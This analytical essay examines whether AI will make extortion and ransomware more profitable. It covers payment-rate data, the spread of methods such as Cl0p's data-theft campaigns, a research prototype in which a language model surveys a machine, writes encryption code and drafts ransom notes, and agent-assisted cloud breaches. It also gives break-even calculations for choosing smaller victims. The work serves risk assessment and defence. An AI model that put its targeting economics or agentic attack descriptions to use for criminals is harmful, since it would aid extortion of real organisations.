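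If somebody then sells the tool as a finished service that takes a day to learn, 0.85% becomes good enough. Every group put off by the effort of learning can switch at the same time, although the underlying AI has not improved. The crime-as-a-service trade is well suited to packaging tools this way, but it can also package tools that do not work. Ciancaglini and Sancho found numerous sellers using the WormGPT name for products that almost certainly had nothing to do with the original.

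Copying can look sudden even when it proceeds at a steady rate. If one group adopts a method and every user inspires one imitator a month, there are 32 users after five months and 1,024 after ten. Half of the 1,024 start using it in the final month. An observer who checked after five months would see about 3% of the eventual users and might conclude that the method had failed to catch on.

Research on innovation usually describes a slower process. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers described adoption as an S-shaped curve that starts with a few adventurous people, speeds up as others see the results and slows down when only reluctant people are left. People also alter an innovation to suit themselves and may take up only part of it. One gang might use AI to sort stolen files and another to translate its messages, without either ever buying an agent that runs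 the whole operation. The steep middle of the curve might still look like a nexus event, so the disagreement is mostly about how steep it is and whether the old method has to decline first.

How suddenly criminals switch depends largely on how well they can see what others earn. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) simulates players who compare their payoff with someone else's and may copy that person's strategy. Strategies with higher payoffs take over when payoffs strongly influence copying, but strategies spread or disappear largely by chance when that influence is weak. The simulation covers attack and defence in general and uses no data on real criminals. Still, it suggests that a profitable AI operation would set off a rush only if others found out how profitable it was, so a group could delay the rush for some time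 by keeping its earnings secret.

### What happened when others copied Cl0p

Ransomware groups have already gone through one wave of copying, which is a useful test of this view. In 2021 Cl0p exploited a flaw in Accellion's file-transfer software, stole data from more than 100 organisations and demanded money for keeping it private, without encrypting anything. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of the victims paid and that Cl0p probably made tens of millions of dollars. The flaw had reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. Coveware helps companies respond to ransomware and belongs to Veeam, which sells backup software.

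Other groups then took up extortion by data theft alone, according to SecurityWeek. This supports the idea that criminals copy a proven success. It gives less support to the idea that they wait for the old method to decline, because Cl0p switched while ransomware that combined encryption with theft was booming.

Returns fell as the method spread and victims learned more about it. Coveware estimates that close to 20% of victims paid in Cl0p's GoAnywhere campaign in early 2023, but only about 2.5% did in the MOVEit campaign a few months later. The total number of payers may still have risen, because 2.5% of the 2,000 to 3,000 organisations affected by MOVEit would be 50 to 75 payers, compared with 20 to 30 for GoAnywhere. In the next campaign, against users of Cleo's software in 2024, Coveware recorded no payments. Cl0p tried again in 2025 with sensitive data from Oracle's business software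 and got one of its weakest responses.

The best-known imitators, who stole data from customers of Snowflake in 2024 and from customer-relations systems in 2025, also made little money. By then, victims had learned that they still had to report a breach if they paid, and that criminals often kept the data anyway. Someone who copies a proven method may therefore start after its most profitable period, particularly if the method relies on inexperienced victims.

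### How far ransomware has declined

Chainalysis estimates ransom payments by tracing cryptocurrency. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports Chainalysis's payment rates, and MEXC's *On-chain Ransomware Payments Declined to $820 Million in 2025* reports the payment total for 2023, the highest on record.

| Year | Share of victims who paid | Total payments |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 72.2% | $1.23 billion |
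| 2024 | 63.8% | $892 million |
| 2025 | 28.8% | $820 million traced, about $900 million expected |

The ransomware payment rate fell sharply in 2025, but total payments hardly changed. The 8% fall in the headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* comes from comparing a preliminary figure for 2025 with a revised figure for 2024. Chainalysis's preliminary figure for 2024 was $813 million, according to The Record, so the total was roughly flat if preliminary figures are used for both years. Criminals' income fell much more between 2023 and 2024, by over a quarter.

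Attackers did have to work harder for the same money. Claimed attacks rose by 50% while total payments stayed flat, so the average income per claimed attack fell by about a third. Some of that fall may not be real, because gangs can invent victims or publish old ones late. The median payment rose by 368% to nearly $60,000, so the victims who still paid generally paid much more.

Coveware's figures come from its own clients and show a gentler decline in the payment rate. *Ransomware payments hit record low* (Paganini, 2025) reports that about 28% of those clients paid in early 2024 and 23% in the third quarter of 2025. The rate was about 20% in the fourth quarter, according to VPN Central's *Google warns ransomware actors are shifting tactics as profits fall*. Chainalysis's and Coveware's rates for 2024 are too far apart to compare their levels, but both sources show a fall.

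The median payment was $300,750 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Coveware's *Patch management goes from hard to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026). It halved to $150,000 in the second quarter, when the payment rate reached a new low, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports a median of $400,000 and an average of $1,025,278 in the third quarter, when the payment rate rose slightly but stayed near its historic low.

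A criminal cares about the payment rate multiplied by the average payment, and in Coveware's cases that product has risen. In the third quarter of 2025, 23% of victims paid an average of $376,941, or about $87,000 per case when those who didn't pay are included. A year later, even a 15% payment rate would have brought in about $154,000 per case. A few very large ransoms can greatly change these averages, and Coveware by Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review* (2026) warns that its casework is not a representative sample of the market.

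Figures from another response firm, GuidePoint Security, suggest the opposite. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the firm's clients paid in half of its 18 negotiations in the third quarter of 2025, but in only about 21% of 29 a year later. The average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000, but income per negotiation still fell from $120,000 to about $66,000. Only about six clients paid in the later quarter, so two or three different decisions would have changed the result considerably.

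New groups are still entering the business. Check Point, another security company, counted 117 ransomware brands that claimed at least one victim in the third quarter of 2026, up from 91 in the second. Of these, 42 had never claimed a victim before, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*. The ten busiest groups accounted for 49% of the 2,830 listed victims, down from 71% in the first quarter. A new brand may just be an old crew under another name, and newcomers may overestimate what they will earn. But if low profits were forcing criminals out of ransomware, the number of groups would be more likely to fall than to rise.

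These figures suggest that extortionists are under pressure, mainly because more of them are sharing a total that has stopped growing. The figures do not yet show a decline large enough to drive most extortionists out.

### Why falling payments may not lead to AI

Even a steeper decline might not make AI more attractive to criminals, because many of the tools Hilt and McArdle have in mind would extort the same victims, who would be just as unwilling to pay. In the example, the AI tool at a success rate of 1% earns $3,000 a week and the old method $2,000. If a third fewer victims paid, the tool would earn about $1,330 and the old method about $1,170, so most of the tool's advantage would disappear. If half as many paid, the old method would earn $750 and the tool $500.

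This happens because the tool in the example makes its extra money by reaching more victims, which raises the total cost, and each victim is now worth less on average. A tool that instead cut the cost of the group's usual ten attempts from $50 to $20 each would save $300 a week however many victims paid, and that saving would matter more to a gang with a smaller profit. Falling ransoms therefore favour AI that replaces paid labour over AI that increases the number of attacks. They also favour AI that opens up a different source of income. Hilt and McArdle argue, for example, that agents could make low-value scams profitable by holding millions of conversations at once.

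Criminals can also switch to a method that needs no AI, and the simplest is to go back to encrypting files. Sophos's *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports that 48% of organisations whose data was encrypted paid, close to the four-year average of about half, while Coveware found that only 15% of victims of data theft alone paid in the second quarter. The median payment in Sophos's data fell from $1 million to $769,000, and more victims restored their systems from backups. Encryption still looks like the better way to make a victim pay, though, and Coveware expects some groups to return to it. AI-run extortion would then have to be more profitable than encryption as well as the failing method a group wanted to leave.

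Criminals can also put more human effort into a few valuable victims. Silent Ransom, a group that steals confidential files from law firms, telephones staff while posing as IT support and has sent people into offices to get at the computers. Coveware says the group's large ransoms were a key reason the average payment reached $1,880,612 in the second quarter of 2026. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes a different approach by the Akira group, which attacked many mid-sized companies, demanded less and was paid more often than average. Both groups adapted a familiar business, as the third law predicts, and neither needed to rush to a new technology.

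### What would count against the view

The forecast is hard to test because Hilt and McArdle do not say how far the old methods must decline, how much better the new one must be or how quickly criminals must then adopt it. If no surge comes, they can say that one of the conditions was not met.

Trend Micro's record does not yet show whether this view is right. In spring 2024, TrendAI thought truly disruptive AI attacks would probably not become widespread for another 12 to 24 months. Near the end of that period, in January 2026, Ciancaglini and Sancho wrote that criminal AI would improve during the year but not explode. In July, Trend Micro presented JADEPUFFER, the ransomware case in which an agent did much of the attack, as a sign that its December forecast had been right. The case is good evidence that agents can do the technical work. But a nexus event also requires evidence that agents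 earn more than the alternatives, and sellers who can package them for others. ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats*, from mid-2026, reports that the company had not yet seen packaged agents on the market, though it expected agents to change the work of ransomware affiliates within 6 to 12 months.

If many established groups adopted AI while their old methods still paid well, that would be strong evidence against this view. Adoption by beginners would be much weaker evidence, because they have a lower threshold for adopting AI.

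Criminals might also fail to copy a successful group. If one group made a well-publicised fortune with agents and sellers offered working versions, but most rivals were still not using agents a year later, something other than a lack of proof would be holding those rivals back. The business problems described by the Cambridge researchers would be an obvious candidate. If adoption instead rose a little after every fall in price or error rate, with no period in which most groups switched together, criminals would probably differ too much for a single threshold to describe them.

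## The view that every fall in cost or failure adds some crime

If potential criminals differ enough that some are always close to finding crime worthwhile, AI doesn't have to reach any particular level of capability before crime rises. Victims differ too, and some are only slightly too poor or too well defended to be worth attacking. Each time attempts get cheaper or succeed more often, a few more people find crime worthwhile and a few more victims become worth attacking, so crime rises gradually.

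### Why imperfect tools could be enough

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, make the economic case for this view. They mainly propose that defenders build AI agents that can break into systems, to learn how criminals will attack before they do. They think this is urgent because criminals can profit from agents that are far from expert. Attackers already accept that most attempts fail, and if each attempt costs almost nothing, a few successes cover the cost of the failures.

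They have in mind a criminal who is technically skilled, wants money and is short mainly of human labour. This criminal cares how much victims pay in total, not which ones pay. An agent that makes things up or gets stuck halfway is still useful, because it can move on to thousands of other targets. It could also just scan systems, test them for weaknesses and follow up partial successes, leaving the rest to a human.

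The success rates that Zhuo and colleagues collected from published tests were often low. The best agent scored 12.5% on CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real flaws in web applications. That score isn't directly comparable to the 0.4% at which the invented AI tool broke even, because exploiting a flaw is enough to pass the benchmark but a criminal also needs the victim to pay.

The argument therefore holds only if labour is what criminals lack and if they can make money once they are inside a system. Zhuo and colleagues assume that labour is the main constraint, and most of their evidence concerns finding and exploiting flaws. The obvious objection is the business problems that the Cambridge researchers describe.

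### How smaller victims become worth attacking

An attempt is profitable only if *pV* is greater than *c*, so a victim is worth attacking only if *V* is more than *c*/*p*, the average cost of one success. In the earlier example, the old method cost $50 an attempt and succeeded 5% of the time. Each success therefore cost $1,000 on average, and the group had no reason to attack anyone worth less than that.

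Cheaper attempts do not always lower the cost of each success. The AI tool cost $20 an attempt, but with a success rate of 1%, each success cost $2,000. Attackers using it earned more overall but needed richer victims. Victims worth less than $1,000 would become profitable targets only if the tool's success rate rose above 2% or its price fell below $10 an attempt. At $5 an attempt and the same success rate, each success would cost $500, so anyone worth between $500 and $1,000 would become a possible target.

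The work of collecting the money limits how small a victim can be and still be worth attacking. Suppose that dealing with each paying victim takes $300 of the group's time. At a success rate of 1%, a victim must be worth at least $800 if an attempt costs $5, and at least $370 if it costs 70 cents. Even if attempts were free, the minimum would be $300. A group at its capacity limit has even less reason to attack small victims. Once attempts are very cheap, AI that could negotiate would put small victims at risk more than any further saving on break-ins would.

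Zhuo and colleagues also expect more attacks on less common software. Working out how to exploit a program costs about the same whether 20 companies use it or 1,000, so attackers have concentrated on popular programs. If the work costs $10,000, the cost per target is $10 for a program with 1,000 vulnerable users and $500 for one with 20. An agent that did the work for $200 would lower the cost for the rarer program to $10 per target.

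Agents might also help criminals get more money from each victim. Criminals have favoured ransomware partly because the same encryption works on any company, so they don't have to understand the victim's business. An agent could read thousands of stolen documents and pick out the ones the victim would pay most to keep private.

Extortionists already attack small companies, however. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites Coveware figures in which the average ransomware victim at the end of 2023 had 231 employees, and about 31% of attacks hit companies with 11 to 100 employees. The victims that AI adds would mostly have to be smaller than these, or companies whose unusual software has protected them until now.

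### What a 70-cent attack leaves out

In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) built a prototype at New York University to test how much of a ransomware attack a language model could run. Their program carried instructions in ordinary English instead of malicious code, and an open-weight model wrote the code during the attack. The model surveyed the computer, picked out sensitive files, chose whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and wrote a ransom note tailored to the victim.

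The researchers tried two models on 30 sets of files, ten for each of a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. The larger model found 69% of the sensitive files the researchers had planted, and the smaller one found 63%. A full run used about 23,000 tokens, the fragments of text AI companies charge for, which the researchers estimated would cost about $0.70 at GPT-5's price. They argue that such low costs make it profitable to extort smaller victims, and that small open-weight models could reduce the cost to zero.

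Open-weight models still need hardware, though, and the test machine had two professional graphics cards. The smaller model also performed worse. In the eight runs where its encryption code took effect, the model followed the intended method correctly only once.

More importantly, the $0.70 covers only what happens on a computer the criminal has already entered. The prototype does not break in, gain administrator rights, spread to other machines, hide from security software, negotiate or collect the payment. Murray and colleagues count several of these among the most time-consuming parts of an attack, and note that criminals could already automate the copying and encrypting of files. They estimate that an average attempt on a smaller company takes one person four to five days. At $30,000 a year, their figure for a Russian security professional, that comes to about $500 in wages. A program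 that does the easiest part of the job would save only a little of that.

### An attack cut from weeks to 72 hours

Cases from 2026 suggest that AI has begun to save time on the expensive steps too. In July the security firm Sygnia described a lone attacker who broke into a global organisation's systems on Amazon's cloud service to extort money. The attack took 72 hours instead of the usual weeks, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* reports that the attacker used well-known techniques and relied on AI for speed and scale, not for new kinds of malware. AI helped to explore the victim's systems, write tools and adapt them to what the attacker found.

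If "weeks" means three weeks, the attacker could now make seven attempts in the time one used to take. Zhuo and colleagues describe this kind of partial automation, which here applies to skilled work that the NYU prototype left out. However, the comparison relies on Sygnia's estimate of how long the job would normally take, because nobody timed the same attacker without AI.

It is also unclear whether the attack made any money. OODA Loop's *Lone Attacker Uses AI to Breach AWS Cloud Environment in 72 Hours* reports that the attacker successfully extorted the victim, but ThaiCERT's *Lone Hacker Uses AI to Successfully Breach AWS Cloud Environment* (2026) mentions only an attempt. Because the victim was a large organisation, the case is evidence that attacks are getting cheaper, but not that criminals are moving on to smaller targets. Support for the claim about smaller targets is so far mostly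 opinion. Conor Sherman, a security executive at Sysdig, which reported JADEPUFFER, told Axios that attackers now try targets they might once have left alone.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an even larger saving, from about two weeks of work to less than 10 hours. The attacker told the team during negotiations that AI agents had made this possible, though an extortionist has reasons to exaggerate. Attackers can also speed up one step without speeding up the rest of the business. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that a profit-seeking attacker's agents collected the logins that quickly, but somebody still has to sell them or turn them into money.

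### Multiplying attackers, attacks, success and harm

Murray and colleagues, many of whom work at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, have tried to put numbers on how such gains add up. They built nine scenarios and estimated the yearly harm in each from the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes, the chance of success and the harm per success. Their most detailed example covers ransomware groups that enter companies with 75 to 250 employees through flaws in internet-facing software, then both steal and encrypt the data. Without AI, they estimate

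10 groups × 200 attacks a year × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The number of groups is small because the researchers count only those likely to attack companies of this size in this way. They start from about 700 ransomware affiliates and assume that 200 of them are organised groups of around ten people, from which they make this selection. They consider anything from 1 to 40 groups plausible, so the total could easily be several times higher or lower.

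The 6.4% is the chance of getting through every technical stage, from breaking in to encrypting the files, but it doesn't include the chance that the victim pays. The researchers assume that 30% of victims pay, which makes *p* in the profit formula about 1.9%. The average payment is $550,000, or $165,000 per successful attack when the victims who refuse are included. Each successful attack also causes $650,000 in recovery costs, so criminals' revenue is only about a fifth of the harm they cause.

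To check whether these numbers are realistic, the researchers work out what a gang would earn. With 200 attacks, a 6.4% success rate and an average ransom of $165,000, a gang takes in $2.1 million a year, or $210,000 per member. After the ransomware platform's share and other costs, they estimate each member keeps perhaps $150,000. That is five times the Russian salary, so the work would be attractive, but it is much less than the $1.9 million that one affiliate of the LockBit group extorted over about three years. They calculate that if all of the roughly 3,000 people working as affiliates earned at this rate, ransoms worldwide would come to about $600 million a year. At the time, Chainalysis's estimate for 2024 was $813 million.

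The check shows that the starting point is reasonable, but it cannot confirm the separate inputs. Half as many attacks with twice the success rate would produce the same income. It also does not test whether the researchers are right about AI, because it describes gangs that don't use it.

### Which inputs AI changes most

The researchers relied on the judgement of nine cybersecurity experts to estimate AI's effect. They asked the experts how each input would change if criminals had a model that could solve particular problems from two benchmarks. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real flaws that companies had paid people to report. The experts gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then estimated again.

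This process was slow and expensive, so the human experts covered only the scenario about smaller companies. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security specialists with different backgrounds. They also ran the simulated specialists on the smaller-company scenario, and the most likely values for some of the inputs are below.

| Input | Without AI | With AI of autumn 2025 | With AI that solves all the benchmark problems |
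|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of breaking in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Chance of gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Share of victims who pay | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Recovery cost per victim | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

Models have improved a great deal since autumn 2025, so the last column is probably more relevant now. In that column, AI mainly brings in more groups and helps them break in. Attacks per group rise by only a quarter, and victims' willingness to pay does not increase.

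The human experts expected a much larger increase in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. They disagreed most about the number of groups, the number of attacks and the harm per attack, and least about the chances of success. Some doubted that AI would bring in many new groups, because the hardest part of becoming an affiliate is getting a platform to accept you. LockBit, for example, asked newcomers for a one-bitcoin deposit. Others thought newcomers could manage without a platform by reusing old ransomware code.

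No single input mattered most in all nine scenarios, but the number of attacks per attacker never did. The simulated specialists expected more attacks to attract the police and strain a group's servers. This counts somewhat against the argument that AI's main contribution is a higher volume of attacks, although more attackers also means more attacks. The results better support the small-victim argument, because the simulated specialists expected AI to draw more groups into attacking small companies, with little change in the number attacking large ones.

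All of this is informed guesswork, much of it generated by a language model, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. It is useful because someone who disagrees can point to the input they think is wrong.

### What happens when attacks double

The multiplication treats its inputs as independent. If each group makes twice as many attacks, the total doubles to about $205 million. If the number of groups and the success rate also double, it reaches about $819 million. An expert can allow for limits when choosing each number, as the simulated specialists did with the police, but the formula itself does not make victims less willing to pay or negotiators busier as attacks increase.

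Murray and colleagues estimated that a ten-person group could realistically manage at most about 150 attacks a year, given the days of work each one takes. They settled on 200 as a compromise between this limit and higher figures based on past attacks and on how often a gang would need to get paid. Using 150 would have lowered their estimate of the harm from $102 million to about $77 million. AI could raise the 150-attack limit, because much of the time is spent on technical work.

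A limit on collecting money works differently. In this example, each group can negotiate with at most 16 victims a year, which is an invented figure. The table shows what happens under this limit if attacks double, along with two other possible responses. It uses the unrounded harm of $815,000 per success, which makes the starting total $104 million.

| Case | Technical successes per group | Ransom income per group | Total harm from 10 groups |
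|---|---|---|---|
| 200 attacks a year | 12.8 | $2.1 million | $104 million |
| 400 attacks, no limits | 25.6 | $4.2 million | $209 million |
| 400 attacks planned, but the group stops at 16 victims | 16 | $2.6 million | $130 million |
| 400 attacks, limit of 16 negotiations, extra victims encrypted anyway | 25.6 | $2.6 million | $193 million |
| 400 attacks, half as many victims pay | 25.6 | $2.1 million | $188 million |
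| 400 attacks, better defences halve the success rate | 12.8 | $2.1 million | $104 million |

With the capacity limit, doubling the attacks raises a group's income by 25% instead of 100%. Harm rises by the same 25% if the group stops once it has enough victims. If it encrypts the extra victims' files anyway, harm rises by about 85%, because those victims have to rebuild their systems whether or not the group negotiates with them. A capacity limit can therefore hold down criminals' profits without protecting many victims.

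Saturation has a similar effect. If victims become half as likely to pay because so many groups are making demands, income stays the same while harm rises by about 80%. Only better defences fully offset the extra attacks. Murray and colleagues left defenders' responses out of the model because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. They also assumed that criminals could get past every guardrail, which makes their estimates of AI's effect higher than if some guardrails held.

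In 2025, claimed ransomware attacks rose by half while total payments hardly changed. That looked more like the case where fewer victims pay than the case with no limits. The gradual view is consistent with this, because it predicts more crime and not necessarily richer criminals, but people who hold it have to explain why groups would keep adding attacks that bring in so little.

Cheap attempts may keep a group attacking even when extra attacks bring in little money. A group that pays $500 in wages for each attempt has a strong reason to cut back at that point, while one that pays a few dollars can carry on for the sake of an occasional ransom.

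## How long earlier crime tools took to spread, and what held them back

The three views imply different patterns in how a crime tool spreads. If business problems hold cybercrime back, criminals should leave a working tool alone until somebody solves a problem such as payment. If criminals switch suddenly, they should make little use of the tool at first, then adopt it quickly at about the time an older method stops being profitable. If every fall in cost or failure rate adds some crime, use should grow steadily as the tool improves.

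Checking these predictions requires knowing when each tool first worked and when large numbers of criminals were using it. Both dates are approximate because early versions often worked only partly and nobody has counted all the users.

### Ransomware before it paid

In 1989 an evolutionary biologist named Joseph Popp sent floppy disks containing the AIDS Trojan, the earliest well-known ransomware, to people who had attended a scientific conference on AIDS. TechTarget's *The history and evolution of ransomware attacks* gives the number of disks as 20,000. The program blocked access to the victim's files and demanded $189, payable to a P.O. box in Panama.

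Popp probably made little money. If each disk cost $2 to copy and post (an invented figure), he would have broken even only if about one recipient in 95 paid. Few had reason to pay, because the program locked and unlocked the files with the same key, and specialists soon found a way to reverse the damage.

In *Cryptovirology*, Young and Yung (2017) describe how their 1996 design removed this flaw. The attacker puts a public key, which can encrypt but not decrypt, inside the virus and keeps the matching private key. On each computer, the virus creates a new random key, encrypts the files with it, encrypts that key with the public key and erases the unencrypted copy of the key. A victim who pays sends the encrypted key to the attacker, who decrypts it with the private key and sends it back. An analyst who takes the virus apart finds nothing that can recover the files, and one victim's key can't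 decrypt another victim's files.

Young and Yung also proposed collecting the ransom in electronic money, which hardly anyone had at the time. They recall critics objecting that the attack achieved no more than deleting a hard drive, or that no victim would ever pay. One expert wrote that their 2004 book on the subject was of "little practical use".

In December of that year a criminal began spreading Gpcode, which encrypted files on Russian computers. *Blackmailer*, by the Russian security company Kaspersky, describes how slowly the encryption improved. The criminal started with a home-made method that Kaspersky easily broke, then spent almost six months studying encryption. In January 2006 the criminal switched to RSA, a standard public-key method, but used a key so short that Kaspersky could still break it. By June the key had grown to 660 bits. Kaspersky estimated that an ordinary computer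 would need 30 years to break it, but released a cure the same day using a method it kept secret.

In 2008, 12 years after Young and Yung presented their design, Virus Bulletin's *File encryption blackmail scam returns* reported a version of GpCode with a 1,024-bit key that nobody had yet broken. Kaspersky still found ways for some victims to recover their files, according to its *GpCode-like Ransomware Is Back*. Most imitators were still using weak encryption.

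Lack of skill clearly held these criminals back. An AI model today could have explained the correct method to Gpcode's author in minutes. But the ransom would still have been low. It was about $70 in 2006, and some earlier victims had paid only about $20. Many of the first victims were banks, advertising agencies and estate agents, which could have paid far more. Victims also had to pay into an account at Yandex, a Russian web company that could in principle have closed the account or helped the police identify its owner.

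Other extortionists used "blockers", simpler programs that lock the screen without encrypting any files. Kaspersky's *The ransomware saga* calls 2007 to 2010 the golden years of blockers. Extortionists had little reason to learn cryptography unless they expected it to earn them more than a blocker would.

### CryptoLocker and its supply of victims

Ransomware first made a lot of money in late 2013. CryptoLocker used sound encryption, accepted Bitcoin and took in $27 million in two months, according to *Behind the rise of ransomware* (2022) by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The paper also reports that ransoms ranged from $300 to $750 and that 30% of victims paid. If these figures are right, 36,000 to 90,000 people paid, out of 120,000 to 300,000 victims.

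Bitcoin removed the need for a company like Yandex, but it had existed since 2009, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Criminals also had other ways to collect payment. Kaspersky reported that a later version of Gpcode, which used strong encryption, asked for prepaid Ukash cards.

CryptoLocker's developers also controlled one of the world's largest botnets, a network of infected computers they were already using to steal bank logins. This let them reach more victims, and reach them faster, than almost any other criminal. The Atlantic Council considers access to victims more important at this stage than clever software or a convenient way to pay. In the six-stage framework of Anderson and colleagues, Bitcoin was a precondition and the botnet was a pathway to scale.

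Others copied the method, and it seems to have spread gradually. The number of new ransomware strains rose every year from 2011 to 2015, when it first passed 100. These counts don't show how many criminals used ransomware, though, because a strain may have had one user or hundreds.

Estimates of ransomware income are too far apart to show how fast it grew. In *Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem*, Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Dupont (2018) traced at least $12.8 million in payments to 35 ransomware families between 2013 and mid-2017. That is less than half of what CryptoLocker alone supposedly made in two months. The FBI reported $209 million in payments for the first three months of 2016. The true total could be much higher than the traced one, because researchers can count only the payments they manage to link to a ransomware family.

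### The move to organisations

Until 2016 most ransoms were between $75 and $750, and victims could not negotiate. SamSam, a group that appeared in the winter of 2015, was the first to attack only organisations. It relied less on new encryption than on spending more time inside each network. A group that broke into a whole network could lock thousands of machines belonging to one owner who could afford a large ransom. An early victim of this kind of extortion, the Hollywood Presbyterian Medical Center in California, paid $17,000 in bitcoin, more than 20 times the usual maximum for an individual.

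Better defences may have pushed criminals towards attacking whole companies. McArdle, the Trend Micro researcher, told the Atlantic Council that improved antivirus software had made attacks on individual computers less effective. Gangs responded by gaining administrator rights to switch the software off. McArdle speculates that they then noticed the same rights let them encrypt all of a company's computers.

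The most capable gangs had been committing bank fraud, but returns were falling. Banks had become better at detecting fraud, and so much stolen data was for sale that the price of a stolen credit card fell from $25 in 2011 to $6 in 2016. In July 2017 the operators of the Dridex botnet launched the BitPaymer ransomware. The makers of the TrickBot banking malware followed with Ryuk in August 2018, and the former operators of GandCrab started REvil in April 2019. By 2018, 81% of ransomware attacks targeted businesses.

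This is the best historical case for the view that criminals switch methods suddenly. An old source of income was shrinking, a new method had been shown to work, and several major gangs adopted it within about two years. Publicity seems to have helped, as Young and Yung describe a spiral in which news of each attack attracted more criminals. However, the evidence about bank fraud is weaker than it looks, because the price of a stolen card shows what sellers of card data earned, while gangs like Dridex's made their money by getting into bank accounts.

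The switch to attacking organisations required little new technology. According to RUSI, the attacks reused many elements of banking malware that had been around for nearly a decade. Groups also built brands, partly so that victims would trust them to hand over the decryption key after payment. More criminals then specialised. Access brokers had existed for years, but after the switch they sold mainly to ransomware groups and began listing each victim's revenue. The security company Recorded Future estimated that ransomware groups carried out 65,000 targeted attacks in 2020.

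Ransoms grew much larger. Google researchers had estimated that Locky and Cerber, the two busiest mass-market families, made at least $7.8 million and $6.9 million. In 2020 REvil may have made $100 million. *Showing the Receipts* (2024) compiled records of about $917 million in likely ransomware payments, including $401 million that went to just 465 Bitcoin addresses between August 2019 and December 2022, an average of about $860,000 per address. This probably overstates the typical ransom, because an address can receive more than one payment and many of these payments seem to have come through a professional negotiator, whom larger victims are more likely to hire.

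Some criminals kept using the older method. *A Tale of Two Markets* (Oosthoek, Cable and Smaragdakis, 2022) analysed 13,500 payments worth $101 million and found that a market for cheap, mass-use ransomware operated alongside ransomware-as-a-service. If all criminals had the same threshold for switching, the market for cheap ransomware should have disappeared once ransomware-as-a-service proved more profitable. Its survival fits the view that criminals differ in what they can do and what they find worthwhile.

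### Kits and rented attacks

An exploit kit is a program that checks the browser of anyone who visits a booby-trapped website and uses a known flaw to install malware. A chart in Trend Micro's *Exploits as a Service* (2016) tracks such kits from 2006. Blackhole, which dates from 2010, was among the most common by 2012, according to a study of it that the analysts Dunham and Hartman presented that year.

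*Manufacturing compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) explains that exploit kits separated the work of exploiting browsers from the rest of the crime, so a customer could bring any malware and pay somebody else to get it onto victims' computers. Blackhole, one such kit, cost about $1,500, with other options such as six-month licences. Its developers kept updating it and added tools for disguising the code and choosing which visitors to attack.

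New flaws remained valuable, though. Krebs on Security's *Crimeware Author Funds Exploit Buying Spree* (2013) reports that Blackhole's author had begun using the profits to buy custom exploits for a more expensive and exclusive kit. Rivals could eventually obtain the same flaws, and by 2016 at least three kits were exploiting a single flaw in Adobe's Flash Player. Finding flaws was therefore a scarce skill in a trade where many people could use them. An AI model that found new ones would have helped kit sellers, who would then have passed the benefit on to hundreds of less skilled customers.

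Malware that steals bank logins spread faster. Zeus, the best-known example, appeared in 2007 and was widely used by about 2010. Such malware was hard enough to use that buyers paid specialists to run it, as Collier and colleagues describe. Phishing kits were much easier to use. Thieves were already tricking users of the internet service AOL out of their passwords in the mid-1990s, and ready-made kits were on sale by the mid-2000s. The kits barely changed after that, so something else must have caused most of the later growth in phishing.

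Denial-of-service attacks took roughly a decade to become a consumer product. In February 2000 a Canadian teenager knocked the websites of Yahoo, eBay and Amazon offline, but anyone who wanted to do the same first had to gather a network of computers. By the early 2010s, services called booters were renting out attacks to customers who, as Collier and colleagues point out, didn't need even the modest skill it takes to use a hacking tool.

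How quickly all these methods spread depended on whether the few people able to package them could make a living selling them and were willing to keep them running.

### Cheap workers against software

The closest precedent for choosing between AI and human labour is CAPTCHA solving. CAPTCHAs are puzzles that websites use to keep automated programs out, and around 2010 most were images of distorted letters. A spammer who wanted thousands of free email accounts had to solve one for each account, and could either buy software to read the letters or pay people to do it.

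In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) tested both software and human solvers. They bought Xrumer, a program for posting spam on forums, and obtained a program written specifically to solve reCaptcha, a widely used type of puzzle. They also sent puzzles from popular websites to eight services that employed human solvers, over a period of up to five months.

| Method | Correct answers | Time per puzzle | Price |
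|---|---|---|---|
| Xrumer, on most puzzles it supported | 100% | 1 second or less | $540 for the program |
| Xrumer, on the hardest puzzle it supported | 35% | 6–7 seconds | $540 for the program |
| Special software, on reCaptcha puzzles from late 2009 | 17–18% | 12–105 seconds | A seller asked $6,500 for a similar product |
| Human services | 86–89% at most services | 14 seconds (median) | $1 to $20 per 1,000 puzzles |

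The human accuracy figures are approximate because the researchers treated the most common answer from the services as correct, and a manual check showed that this answer was wrong about 8% of the time. The gap between people and software on difficult puzzles is far too large for this error to matter.

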